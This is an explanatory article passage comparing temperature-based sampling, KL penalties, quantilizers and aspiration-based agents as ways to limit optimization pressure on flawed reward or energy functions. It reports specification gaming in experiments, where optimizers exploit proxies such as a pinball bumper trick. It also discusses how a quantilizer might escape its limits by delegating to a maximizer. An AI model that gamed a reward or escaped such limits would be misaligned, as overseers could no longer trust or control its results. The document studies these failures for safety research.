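Without the KL penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect. A model rewarded for good stories would write the single best story every time. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task such as translation, where a user may want only the best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable translation is often a poor one.

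With the penalty, training updates the pretrained model on evidence. Let exp(−E(x)) be the probability that a reader would find text x inoffensive. The Boltzmann distribution at T = 1 is then the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the pretrained model is the prior and the evidence is that the reader found the text inoffensive.

Suppose the pretrained model writes text A 80% of the time and text B 20% of the time, and the reader approves of A with probability 0.5 and of B with probability 1. Updating on one approval gives A a probability of 67%. At T = 0.5, each approval probability is squared, as if two independent readers had approved, and A's probability falls to 50%. At T = 0.1, it is as if ten had approved, and A's probability falls to 0.4%, whereas a minimizer would always return B.

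On this reading, the correct temperature is 1 if the energy is the negative logarithm of a probability, and any lower temperature counts the same evidence more than once. But the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons don't usually correspond to such probabilities, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings like temperature.

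Treating the task as sampling from a target distribution separates two decisions that reinforcement learning combines. Designers first define the distribution they want, then choose how to approximate it, such as by fine-tuning the model or by generating texts and discarding the unacceptable ones. When a system misbehaves, they can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

### Generative flow networks

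In drug discovery, researchers sample because they know their scores are only proxies. A simulation of how a molecule binds to a protein is a cheap stand-in for laboratory tests, which themselves stand in for trials in patients. If a laboratory tests a batch of molecules that all resemble the top-scoring one, a single error in the score can waste the whole batch.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) produce a varied batch instead. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. A GFlowNet generates each object x with probability proportional to a positive reward R(x). If R(x) = exp(−E(x)/T), the objects follow the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T with a flat reference. Raising the reward to a higher power has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

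The network builds a molecule piece by piece, and the same molecule can often be built in several orders. A method that treats every order as a separate result favours molecules that can be built in more orders. If two molecules have equal rewards but one can be built in six orders and the other in two, such a method produces the first three times as often.

GFlowNets avoid this by treating construction as water flowing through pipes. The water enters at the empty molecule and leaves at the finished ones, and the outflow at each finished molecule equals its reward. At every partial molecule, the total inflow from all routes must equal the total outflow. Training adjusts a neural network's estimates of the flows until they balance. The program then chooses each next piece in proportion to the flow through it, so it produces each finished molecule with probability proportional to its reward.

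Methods such as Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes changes and accepts or rejects them, can sample the same distribution, but they must run a new search for each sample. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes the GFlowNet as moving that computation into training, after which one pass through the network produces a sample.

Because the reference is flat, the temperature in this basic form sets only how selective the generator is. It doesn't keep outputs near anything known to be safe. Many mediocre molecules can also outweigh a few excellent ones, as forbidden plans outweighed allowed ones in the guardrail example.

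Bengio has since made uncertainty central to a proposal for AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Such a system has a use for many plausible theories, because the best-fitting theory alone gives no indication of how likely it is to be wrong. The system would sample beliefs, which is different from an agent choosing its actions at random.

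### Temperature as a limit on exploitation

Dai and Du apply the argument from distrust to any system that combines a generator with a verifier, a program that scores finished answers. They note that verifiers are learned or incomplete, and that the temperature limits how far the output can move from the generator and therefore how much an inaccurate verifier can be exploited.

Sampling at a lower temperature amplifies the verifier's errors. Suppose the verifier gives a bad answer an energy 3 lower than it deserves. At temperature T, this error multiplies the odds of sampling that answer, relative to any correctly scored one, by exp(3/T), which is 4.5 at T = 2, 20 at T = 1 and 3.3 million at T = 0.2. The error affects a minimizer only if it gives the bad answer the lowest energy, in which case the minimizer returns that answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for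 the true reward lost to a faulty proxy, and the proxy's error enters it through the same exponential.

The argument also applies to planning. LeCun's agent searches for the plan with the lowest energy, but other planners draw many action sequences, simulate each one and average them with weights of exp(−E/T). Dai and Du show that this approximates the average of a Boltzmann distribution over whole plans. They also warn that applying the formula in an unpredictable world raises the probability of lucky events as well as of good actions.

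How cautious an agent is at a given temperature depends on which distribution the temperature is applied to. Suppose an agent has two actions that are equally likely under p₀. The safe action always leads to an energy of 1, while the risky one leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. At T = 1, the Boltzmann distribution over complete outcomes contains the risky action 58% of the time, because it favors the lucky result as if the agent could select it. If the designers instead hold the odds of the two results fixed and apply the formula to each action's average energy, the probability of the risky action falls to 1.8%.

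### Sampling from a sharpened language model

Sampling would be less attractive if it gave much worse answers than optimization. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested it on language models by sampling complete answers x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's own probability of x. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The resulting distribution is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −log p(x), a flat reference and a temperature of 1/4.

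Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program samples them with the Metropolis–Hastings method. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there on. It compares the probabilities of the old and new versions under the sharpened distribution and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each. The result sets the probability of accepting the new version. After ten attempts, the program moves on to the next block. Lowering the temperature of each token separately takes much less compute but produces a different distribution.

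Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method they used to train the same models on mathematics problems. The benchmarks were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single try.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature per token | Power sampling | GRPO |
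|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
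| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics, which GRPO had trained them on, and beat it on programming. Power sampling's very large lead on programming for Phi-3.5-mini owes more to GRPO's failure than to power sampling's strength, because GRPO left that model worse than before training. Much of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from sampling each token at a low temperature, and power sampling added another 1.5 to 15 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models.

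Power sampling's clearest advantage was diversity. Given several attempts at each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems with power sampling than with GRPO. With many attempts, power sampling did as well as the original model, while GRPO levelled off lower. GRPO's answers were concentrated where the original model's probability was highest, so repeated attempts added less.

Accuracy on MATH500 was best at α = 4 and changed little above α = 2. Raising α further, towards the single most probable answer, did not help. This favours sampling, though by a small margin. The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

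These experiments are good evidence that sampling does not reduce accuracy too much. They are much weaker evidence that sampling protects against a bad energy function, because the energy came from the model's own probability and there was no outside reward to exploit.

### Rare outputs within a KL budget

The main objection to controlling a system by KL divergence is that a KL budget limits only an average. Suppose one output would do great harm and has a one-in-a-billion chance under p₀. The energy function mistakenly gives it an energy of −20 and gives every other output an energy of 0. The harmful output's probability is 0.002% at T = 2, 3% at T = 1.16, and 33% at T = 1.

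At T = 1.16, the harmful output has become 30 million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about half a nat. If energy is normally distributed, the same divergence corresponds to lowering the average energy by one standard deviation.

Measuring the divergence beforehand may not help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it from between 1,000 and 10,000 reference samples per prompt. A one-in-a-billion output would almost never be among them, so the estimate would almost always be zero. A sampler that considers only a few thousand candidates from p₀ would almost never find the harmful output either, but that protection comes from the small number of draws, not the temperature. A cap on the probability ratio would limit this output's probability whatever its energy.

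## The case for capping how far any outcome is favoured

Supporters of a cap plan for the worst case, in which some outcome has a misleadingly low energy and nobody knows which one. They therefore limit how much selection can raise the probability of any outcome. Their usual rule is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015.

### Mild optimization

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how to build an AI system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything it can reach into pink-painted cars. Taylor et al. (2016), with Yudkowsky as a co-author, included mild optimization in their research agenda. A mild optimizer would use no more effort or ingenuity than its goal requires.

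Many AI systems already optimize mildly because they can't do any better, but this protection weakens as the systems improve. Programmers sometimes add limits, such as restricting how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing it, or stopping a model's training early so that it doesn't overfit its data. Taylor et al. regard early stopping as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. They want a general method, and note that nobody has settled how to measure "optimizing too hard".

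Giving the system a modest goal doesn't solve the problem. An agent that must make exactly 1,000 paperclips can still use every available resource to become more certain that it has made 1,000. Another old idea is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that passes a threshold, with no upper limit on the outcome. If the threshold is a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan the agent considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass.

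### The quantilizer

A quantilizer sorts the outputs by energy, keeps the lowest-energy ones until their total reference probability reaches q, and draws one of them in proportion to its reference probability:

Q(x) = p₀(x)/q if x is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

If one output straddles the boundary, it gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the rule reproduces the reference distribution, and as q falls towards zero it approaches minimization over the outputs that p₀ allows. If the energy at the boundary is known, a program can apply the rule by drawing from p₀ until an output's energy falls below that value, which takes 1/q draws on average.

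The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(x) be any cost that the energy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. No output is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under p₀, so

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ [p₀(x)/q] c(x) = (1/q) × Σ p₀(x) c(x)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the reference distribution. This holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is or which outputs carry it. If c is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of the disaster. At q = 0.01, a disaster with a reference probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The one-in-a-billion output with a mistaken energy of −20, which Boltzmann sampling at T = 1.16 returned 3% of the time, has a probability of at most one in 10 million.

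MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among rules that limit cost in this way. If a rule makes some output more than 1/q times as likely, a cost that falls only on that output breaks the guarantee, so every rule with the guarantee must stay within the cap. The quantilizer has the lowest average energy of these rules because it gives the lowest-energy outputs as much probability as the cap allows before it uses any others. Boltzmann sampling likewise has the lowest average energy among rules that stay within a limit on KL divergence.

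Taylor et al. describe the same result as a game against an adversary. The adversary picks the worst cost function it can for the designer, but the average cost of a draw from p₀ must not be high. A designer who finds this assumption too pessimistic has less reason to quantilize.

### The price of the cap

Capping the ratio gives a somewhat higher average energy than Boltzmann sampling at the same KL divergence. If energies under the reference distribution follow a standard normal distribution, the quantilizer samples from the best 1%, which lie below −2.33 and average −2.67. Each of these outputs is exactly 100 times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Boltzmann sampling reaches the same divergence at a temperature of 0.33, with an average energy of −3.03. The table also includes best-of-100 and a Boltzmann sampler with the same divergence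 as best-of-100.

| Rule | Average energy | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum probability ratio | Ratio for an outcome of energy −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | −2.67 | 4.61 | 100 | 100 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.33 | −3.03 | 4.61 | no limit | about 800,000 |
| Best-of-100 | −2.51 | 3.62 | 100 | 100 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.37 | −2.69 | 3.62 | no limit | about 270,000 |

At equal KL divergence, the quantilizer improves energy by about an eighth less than the Boltzmann sampler, but it keeps extreme outcomes rare. An energy of −6 or lower has a probability of about one in a billion under the reference distribution. The quantilizer raises this to one in 10 million, and the Boltzmann sampler at T = 0.33 raises it to about one in 660. Half of the Boltzmann sampler's outputs are more than 100 times as likely under it as under the reference distribution.

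If the energy function's errors are about equally common at every energy level, the Boltzmann sampler's lower average energy is a real gain. If extremely low energies are usually signs of a mistake, much of that gain is illusory, and the cap is worth the higher average energy.

### Best-of-N as a temperature

Best-of-N looks like a third kind of rule, but it is also Boltzmann sampling with a different energy. Let u(x) be the fraction of the reference distribution with a higher energy than x. Best-of-N returns x when x is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all have higher energies. If ties never happen, the probability is

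p(x) = N p₀(x) u(x)^(N−1) = N p₀(x) exp(−(N − 1) × [−log u(x)])

Dai and Du note that this is the Boltzmann formula with −log u(x) as the energy and 1/(N − 1) as the temperature. Best-of-2 therefore samples at a temperature of 1, and best-of-100 at about 0.01. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact formula for a language model, where the same text can be drawn more than once. This formula has an extra factor for repeated draws, which becomes a constant when repeats are unlikely.

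The new energy depends only on an output's rank. It is 0 for the best output, 0.69 for the median and never negative. The exponential is therefore at most 1, so no output becomes more than N times as likely. A mistaken energy of −20 can move an output to the top of the ranking but no further. Ranking also removes the problem of units, because rescaling the energies has no effect on best-of-N or on a quantilizer.

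Ordinary Boltzmann sampling has a cap too if the energies are bounded. Suppose they all lie between E_min and E_max. The normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(−E/T) under p₀, so it is at least exp(−E_max/T), and therefore

p(x)/p₀(x) = exp(−E(x)/T)/Z ≤ exp((E_max − E_min)/T)

For energies between 0 and 1, any temperature of 0.22 or more keeps the ratio below 100. If the energies have no lower limit, designers can clip them, for example by treating every energy below −3 as −3. In the normal example at T = 0.33, this lowers the maximum ratio to 148 and gives an average energy of −2.43. A quantilizer with the same cap would reach an average of −2.80.

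Lowering the temperature of the clipped sampler towards zero turns it into a quantilizer. Clipping gives all outputs with energies of −3 or below the same minimum energy, so the sampler draws among them in proportion to p₀. These outputs make up 0.135% of the reference distribution, which gives q = 0.00135 and a cap of about 740. Supporters of temperature and supporters of a cap therefore disagree partly about whether an output should be favoured more for having energy below some floor.

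*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines the two controls in a rule that draws N outputs and then chooses among them with weights of exp(−E/T). As N grows, the average reward approaches that of the Boltzmann distribution, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a formula for the resulting distribution, which approaches the reference distribution p₀ at very high temperature and becomes best-of-N at zero. At every temperature, the rule makes an output at most N times as likely as it is under p₀, because it can't return an output that it didn't draw, and the chance of drawing x at least once in N attempts is at most N p₀(x).

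Temperature still matters with a cap of this size. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses the same kind of selection in a simplified model where the reward gives the wrong weights to an answer's features. With 50 draws, the error was lowest at an intermediate temperature, because colder selection exaggerated the reward's mistakes and hotter selection made too little use of its correct information. The best temperature rose as the reward became less accurate.

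### Finding a reference distribution

Taylor et al. consider the choice of p₀ the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from p₀ must be safe, and a random draw from its best 1% must be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict, because a distribution of cautious actions may contain few solutions, and one broad enough to include ingenious plans may also include dangerous ones.

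A quantilizer's bound on disaster is useful only if plans drawn from the reference distribution p₀ solve the task much more often than they cause a disaster. Let g be the probability that a plan drawn from p₀ solves the task, and d the probability that it causes a disaster. Most of the quantilizer's outputs can solve the task only if q is not much larger than g, which makes the bound on disaster about d/g. If d is one in a million and g is 1%, the bound is one in 10,000. If only one plan in 100 million solves the task, d/g is 100 and the bound is useless. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to tasks that plans drawn from p₀ sometimes solve, such as routine engineering, than to a scientific breakthrough that they would almost never achieve.

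MIRI suggests taking p₀ from human behaviour, weighting each action by how likely a person is to perform it. The quantilizer would then be a compromise between a person and an optimizer. If people almost never try to reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal disease, a quantilizer told to reduce cancer rates would rarely do so either, even if the plan scored highly on its flawed goal. A pretrained language model is a more practical source of samples. But its outputs inherit any flaws in its data and training, and rare harms are as hard to measure as they are for a KL budget.

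Supporters reply that p₀ only has to be safe on average, which is a weaker requirement than an energy function with no serious errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be fine, even though the picker has no reason to trust any particular apple. But the same work calls quantilizing risky because it gives designers a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

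An example with normally distributed energies shows how this could happen. Suppose the lowest-energy outputs, which have a total probability of 1 in 100,000 under p₀, score so low because of an error in the energy function, and each causes 1,000 units of harm that the energy leaves out.

| q | Average energy | Outputs that exploit the error | Expected hidden harm | Energy plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
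| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −1.75 | 0.01% | 0.1 | −1.65 |
| 0.01 | −2.67 | 0.1% | 1 | −1.67 |
| 0.001 | −3.37 | 1% | 10 | 6.63 |
| 0.0001 | −3.96 | 10% | 100 | 96 |

The average energy, which the designers can see, improves at every step. The true result is best at about q = 0.026, where it is −1.94, and then gets worse quickly. To find that value, the designers would need an estimate of the expected hidden harm under p₀, which they don't have. At q = 0.001, they would have to notice a harm that appears in one output out of 100. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which adapts quantilizing to agents that learn from rewards, lists as an open question how an agent could adjust its own threshold.

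A quantilizer might also escape its limits by building or hiring a maximizer. MIRI argues that delegating to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under p₀ and would stay rare under the quantilizer. A satisficer lacks this protection, because a plan made by a maximizer it builds would pass its threshold. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer still has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both points can be true, because the cap limits the probability of the initial delegation but does not constrain the new agent afterwards. The limit is also weak if p₀ comes from people who routinely hand their work to optimizing software.

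### When imitation or full optimization does better

The guarantee also assumes that the hidden costs are never negative, so whatever the energy leaves out can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. Carey treats an action's true performance as the sum of a known reward and a hidden one, and assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k when people demonstrate the task. The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed performance over all hidden rewards that meet this condition.

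If the hidden reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. When the upper limit is zero, its guaranteed minimum performance is its average known reward minus k/q.

If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, the best strategy is to imitate the demonstrations exactly, and any other strategy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average to zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But the actions with the highest known reward might all come from the harmful half, and a quantilizer would then choose only those. Imitation avoids this because it keeps the benefits and harms in their original proportions.

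If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 discards 99% of the demonstrated actions, and all the hidden benefits could be among them. The demonstrations may be good on average, but that gives no information about the 1% it keeps. The quantilizer can therefore lose as much as an optimizer while earning less of the known reward.

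Carey doubts that adding an imitation term to the reward would protect designers. A system that scores each action by a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations, then picks the top scorer, still puts all its probability on one action. If that action had a reference probability of one in a million, the system has made it a million times as likely. The KL-penalized training described earlier avoids this failure because its target is a whole distribution, but it still sets no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become.

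These results make quantilizing a specialized tool. It suits tasks like managing an investment account, where the known reward captures the gains and the unmeasured effects, such as triggering a market crash, are nearly all bad. It works less well when actions have large side effects, both good and bad.

Carey also ran experiments in three environments where a proxy diverges from the true score. In the first, a car in a valley was rewarded for being far to the right, and in the second, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick that Carey counted as a failure. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of a set of human attempts.

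The optimizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player used the trick. The quantilizers had better true scores than the optimizers in each task. At q = 0.01, quantilizing also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but larger values of q brought little improvement there. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

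The pinball result was the most surprising, because only that task satisfied the assumptions of the guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain it. Carey had 3,835 attempts for the robot but only 380 for pinball, so the best 1% was 38 attempts for the robot and about four for pinball. Training on so few examples gives a poor approximation of a quantilizer. The experiments support quantilizing over unlimited optimization of a bad proxy, but they don't settle whether it usually does better than copying people.

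### Aiming at a target level

A quantilizer still treats lower energy as better. Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have tried to remove that assumption. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* starts from the worry that there may be no objective function that is safe to maximize, and proposes that an agent should never maximize any function of the state of the world. Its users instead give it an aspiration, a target level for some measurable quantity. The agent tries to make the expected total equal to the target, whereas a satisficer would accept any total above it.

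*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates the method with a simplified problem in which a household robot buys apples. The market sells packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. It can walk there, take public transport that arrives in time two times out of three, or stay at home. If the target is 2.5 apples, at least two plans meet it on average. In the first, the robot walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home. In the second, it takes public transport and, if it arrives in time, buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, aiming for an average of 3.75 apples in that case.

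The algorithm computes the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach after each action. If an action can meet the target exactly, the algorithm picks it. Otherwise, it picks one action that would fall short and one that would overshoot, and randomizes between them so that the expected total equals the target. After each step, it sets a new target that keeps the overall expectation unchanged. The post proves that the agent meets its original target as long as the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

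A correct average is a weak guarantee by itself. If the goal were to restore the climate to its pre-industrial temperature, an agent could achieve the right expected temperature by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore prefer intermediate actions and add safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the environment and how much power it gives the agent.

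*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The method's preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Quantilizing over complete policies is much harder, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and a simple quantilizer would have to rank a large share of them.

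Many policies usually meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues use the safety criteria to choose among them. This could work better than a quantilizer's random choice when unsafe plans are common, because the criteria can reject plans that randomization would often select. But the criteria are heuristics and may contain errors. The method also has no reference distribution, so only the criteria can limit how unusual the chosen plan is.

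A target level can be combined with either of the other rules. In the informal introduction to the project, the agent may optimize its own randomness to some extent, for example by maximizing entropy under a constraint, because entropy is a property of the policy and not of the world. Suppose the target is an average energy of −2 in the normal example. The Boltzmann distribution at T = 0.5 reaches it with the smallest KL divergence, 2 nats, but doesn't cap how much more likely an outcome can become. A quantilizer at q = 0.058 reaches it with the smallest maximum probability ratio, making no outcome more than about 17 times as likely, and has a KL divergence of 2.85 nats.

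## Does temperature measure optimization pressure?

Within one model, temperature correctly ranks settings by optimization pressure, because lowering it never reduces that pressure. Across models, the same temperature can leave the reference distribution almost unchanged or amount to minimizing the energy, depending on the energy's units, the number of dimensions and the number of candidates. Temperature is also harder to interpret when a model was fitted to too little data, because lowering it may correct an error in the model.

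### One model at different temperatures

Write β for 1/T and ⟨E⟩ for the average energy under the Boltzmann distribution. Putting the Boltzmann formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = −β⟨E⟩ − log Z

A small rise in β changes each output's probability at the rate −p(x)(E(x) − ⟨E⟩), so outputs with below-average energy gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying that rate by E(x) and adding up over all outputs shows that ⟨E⟩ falls at a rate equal to the variance of the energy, Var(E). Meanwhile log Z falls at the rate ⟨E⟩. The rate of change of the KL divergence is therefore

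dKL/dβ = −⟨E⟩ + β Var(E) + ⟨E⟩ = β Var(E)

Neither β nor a variance can be negative, so the KL divergence never decreases as the temperature falls. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for policies that control robots. In the three-outcome example, with energies 0, 1 and 3, the variance at T = 1 is 0.44. Raising 1/T from 1 to 1.1 should add about 0.044 nats to the divergence, and the exact increase is 0.043.

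The maximum probability ratio gives the same ordering. As 1/T increases, its logarithm grows at the rate ⟨E⟩ − E_min, which can't be negative because an average can't be below the minimum. The chance of drawing an output below any chosen energy level also never falls as the sampler cools. Lowering a given model's temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 therefore increases the pressure or leaves it unchanged.

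The size of the increase is harder to predict, because the variance can change abruptly. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion output with a mistaken energy of −20, cooling from T = 1.16 to T = 1 raises the KL divergence from about half a nat to 6.1 nats. With standard normal energies, where the variance is the same at every temperature, the same cooling raises it only from 0.37 to 0.50 nats.

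### The units of the energy

Multiplying every energy by ten changes the optimization pressure from Boltzmann sampling at a fixed temperature. It doesn't change the pressure from minimization, quantilizing or best-of-N, because these methods use only the ranking of the energies. In the three-outcome example, multiplying the energies by ten raises the KL divergence of Boltzmann sampling at T = 1 from 0.385 nats to 1.098 nats, almost the same as the 1.099 nats from full minimization.

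Training may not determine the scale of a model's energies. LeCun and colleagues point out that a system for making decisions only needs the correct answer to have the lowest energy, no matter how much higher the other energies are. Two models trained to that standard could agree on every answer even if one has energies ten times as large. But a model trained to match the probabilities in its data does have a natural scale, because training fits it at T = 1.

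Separately trained energies cause more trouble when designers add them together. Dai and Du recommend adding energies to combine requirements, such as a robot's destination and the obstacles it must avoid, but note that success depends on the energies' relative scales. Suppose plan A has a task energy of 0 and a guardrail energy of 2, while plan B has 3 and 0. Plan A wins because its total is 2 and plan B's is 3. If the guardrail model had used units ten times as small, plan A's total would be 20 and plan B would win. Temperature applies to the total, so changing it can't correct a mismatch between the parts. Minimization has the same problem.

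Even when energies share a scale, the same temperature can apply different amounts of optimization pressure. Suppose T = 0.2, good answers have energy 0, and bad answers have energy 1. If the reference distribution already produces good answers 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.10 nats and good answers become 1.11 times as likely. If it produces them 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.09 nats and good answers become 60 times as likely.

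Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, found the same effect in a test with eight possible outputs. They kept the reference distribution and the range of rewards fixed and changed only which outputs received the high rewards. The divergence was small when the high rewards went to outputs that were already common, and much larger when they went to rare ones.

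Dividing the energies by their standard deviation under the reference distribution p₀ removes the units. The rescaled temperature then tracks optimization pressure at high temperatures, where the KL divergence is close to Var(E)/(2T²), with the variance taken under p₀, but it can mislead at low temperatures. In the example with good and bad answers, the standard deviation is 0.3 when good answers are common and 0.1 when they are rare, so T = 0.2 becomes 0.67 and 2.0 respectively. The higher rescaled temperature would normally mean weaker selection, but the KL divergence is about 20 times as large when good answers are rare.

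### The same temperature in 1,000 dimensions

In many dimensions, outputs sampled at low temperature can still be far from the minimum. For example, if the energy is E(x) = |x|²/2, half the squared distance from the origin, and the reference distribution is flat, then at temperature T each coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance T and contributes T/2 to the energy on average. In d dimensions the average energy is therefore dT/2, with standard deviation T√(d/2).

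| Dimensions | Average energy at T = 1 | Standard deviation | Temperature for an average energy of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 22 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 dimensions, samples at T = 1 have an energy of 500, give or take 22. The minimum is 0, but the chance of a sample having an energy below even 250 is less than 10⁻⁴¹. Although the origin is the single most probable point, the amount of space at a distance r from it grows as r⁹⁹⁹. There is so little space near the minimum that samples almost never land there.

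In such a model, minimizing and sampling give quite different kinds of output. If the model fits its data well at T = 1, the training examples also have energies near 500, and minimizing the energy gives a point unlike any of them. Sampling is the better way to get typical outputs, but it can't produce the best-scoring output at any ordinary temperature.

Selection can be strong even when samples remain far from the minimum. The variance of the energy is dT²/2, so the formula for the growth of the KL divergence gives an increase of (d/2) log 2 each time the temperature halves. That is 0.35 nats in one dimension and 347 nats in 1,000. In 1,000 dimensions, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.5 greatly increases optimization pressure but leaves the samples at an energy of about 250, far above the minimum.

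### Freezing

With other energy functions, the sampler gets close to the minimum at a temperature well above zero. The standard example is from *The Random Energy Model* (Derrida, 1980), which introduces a solvable model of a spin glass, a magnetic material with disordered interactions. The model gives each of 2^N configurations an independent random energy from a normal distribution. Below a critical temperature, the system is "completely frozen", meaning its probability is concentrated on a few configurations with energies close to the minimum, and further cooling has almost no effect.

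The threshold comes from counting. For M candidates with standard normal energies, the expected number near energy E is proportional to M exp(−E²/2), which drops below about one when E reaches −√(2 ln M). Almost certainly no candidate lies much lower. The Boltzmann formula, meanwhile, puts the average energy at −1/T if the supply of candidates is unlimited. The sampler runs out of candidates when these two energies meet, at

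T = 1/√(2 ln M)

For 10,000 candidates this is 1/4.29, or 0.23. It falls slowly as the number of candidates grows, to 0.19 for a million and 0.13 for a trillion. At the threshold, the normal formula 1/(2T²) predicts a KL divergence of ln M. Returning a single candidate out of M equally likely ones gives the same divergence, so optimization pressure can't increase any further.

Derrida's transition is sharp only when the number of configurations is very large. The table shows 10,000 candidates with energies at evenly spaced percentiles of a standard normal distribution, so the lowest energy is −3.89.

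| Temperature | Average energy, unlimited supply | Average energy, 10,000 candidates | Probability of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.97 | 3% |
| 0.33 | −3 | −2.78 | 15% |
| 0.233 | −4.29 | −3.40 | 39% |
| 0.1 | −10 | −3.86 | 91% |

The change is gradual at this size. At the threshold, the sampler has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, while the formula for an unlimited supply gives 9.2. By T = 0.1 the sampler is nearly a minimizer, so lowering the temperature another tenfold, to 0.01, would make little practical difference.

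Monthus and Garel, in *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*, measured freezing by the chance that two independent samples are the same configuration. In a very large system, this chance is essentially zero above the critical temperature T_c and averages 1 − T/T_c below it, so at half the critical temperature two samples match half the time on average. In their simulations, which went up to 2²⁰ (about a million) configurations, the chance at the critical temperature fell slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of configurations. By that rule, going from 10,000 configurations to 100 million would reduce it by about 30%.

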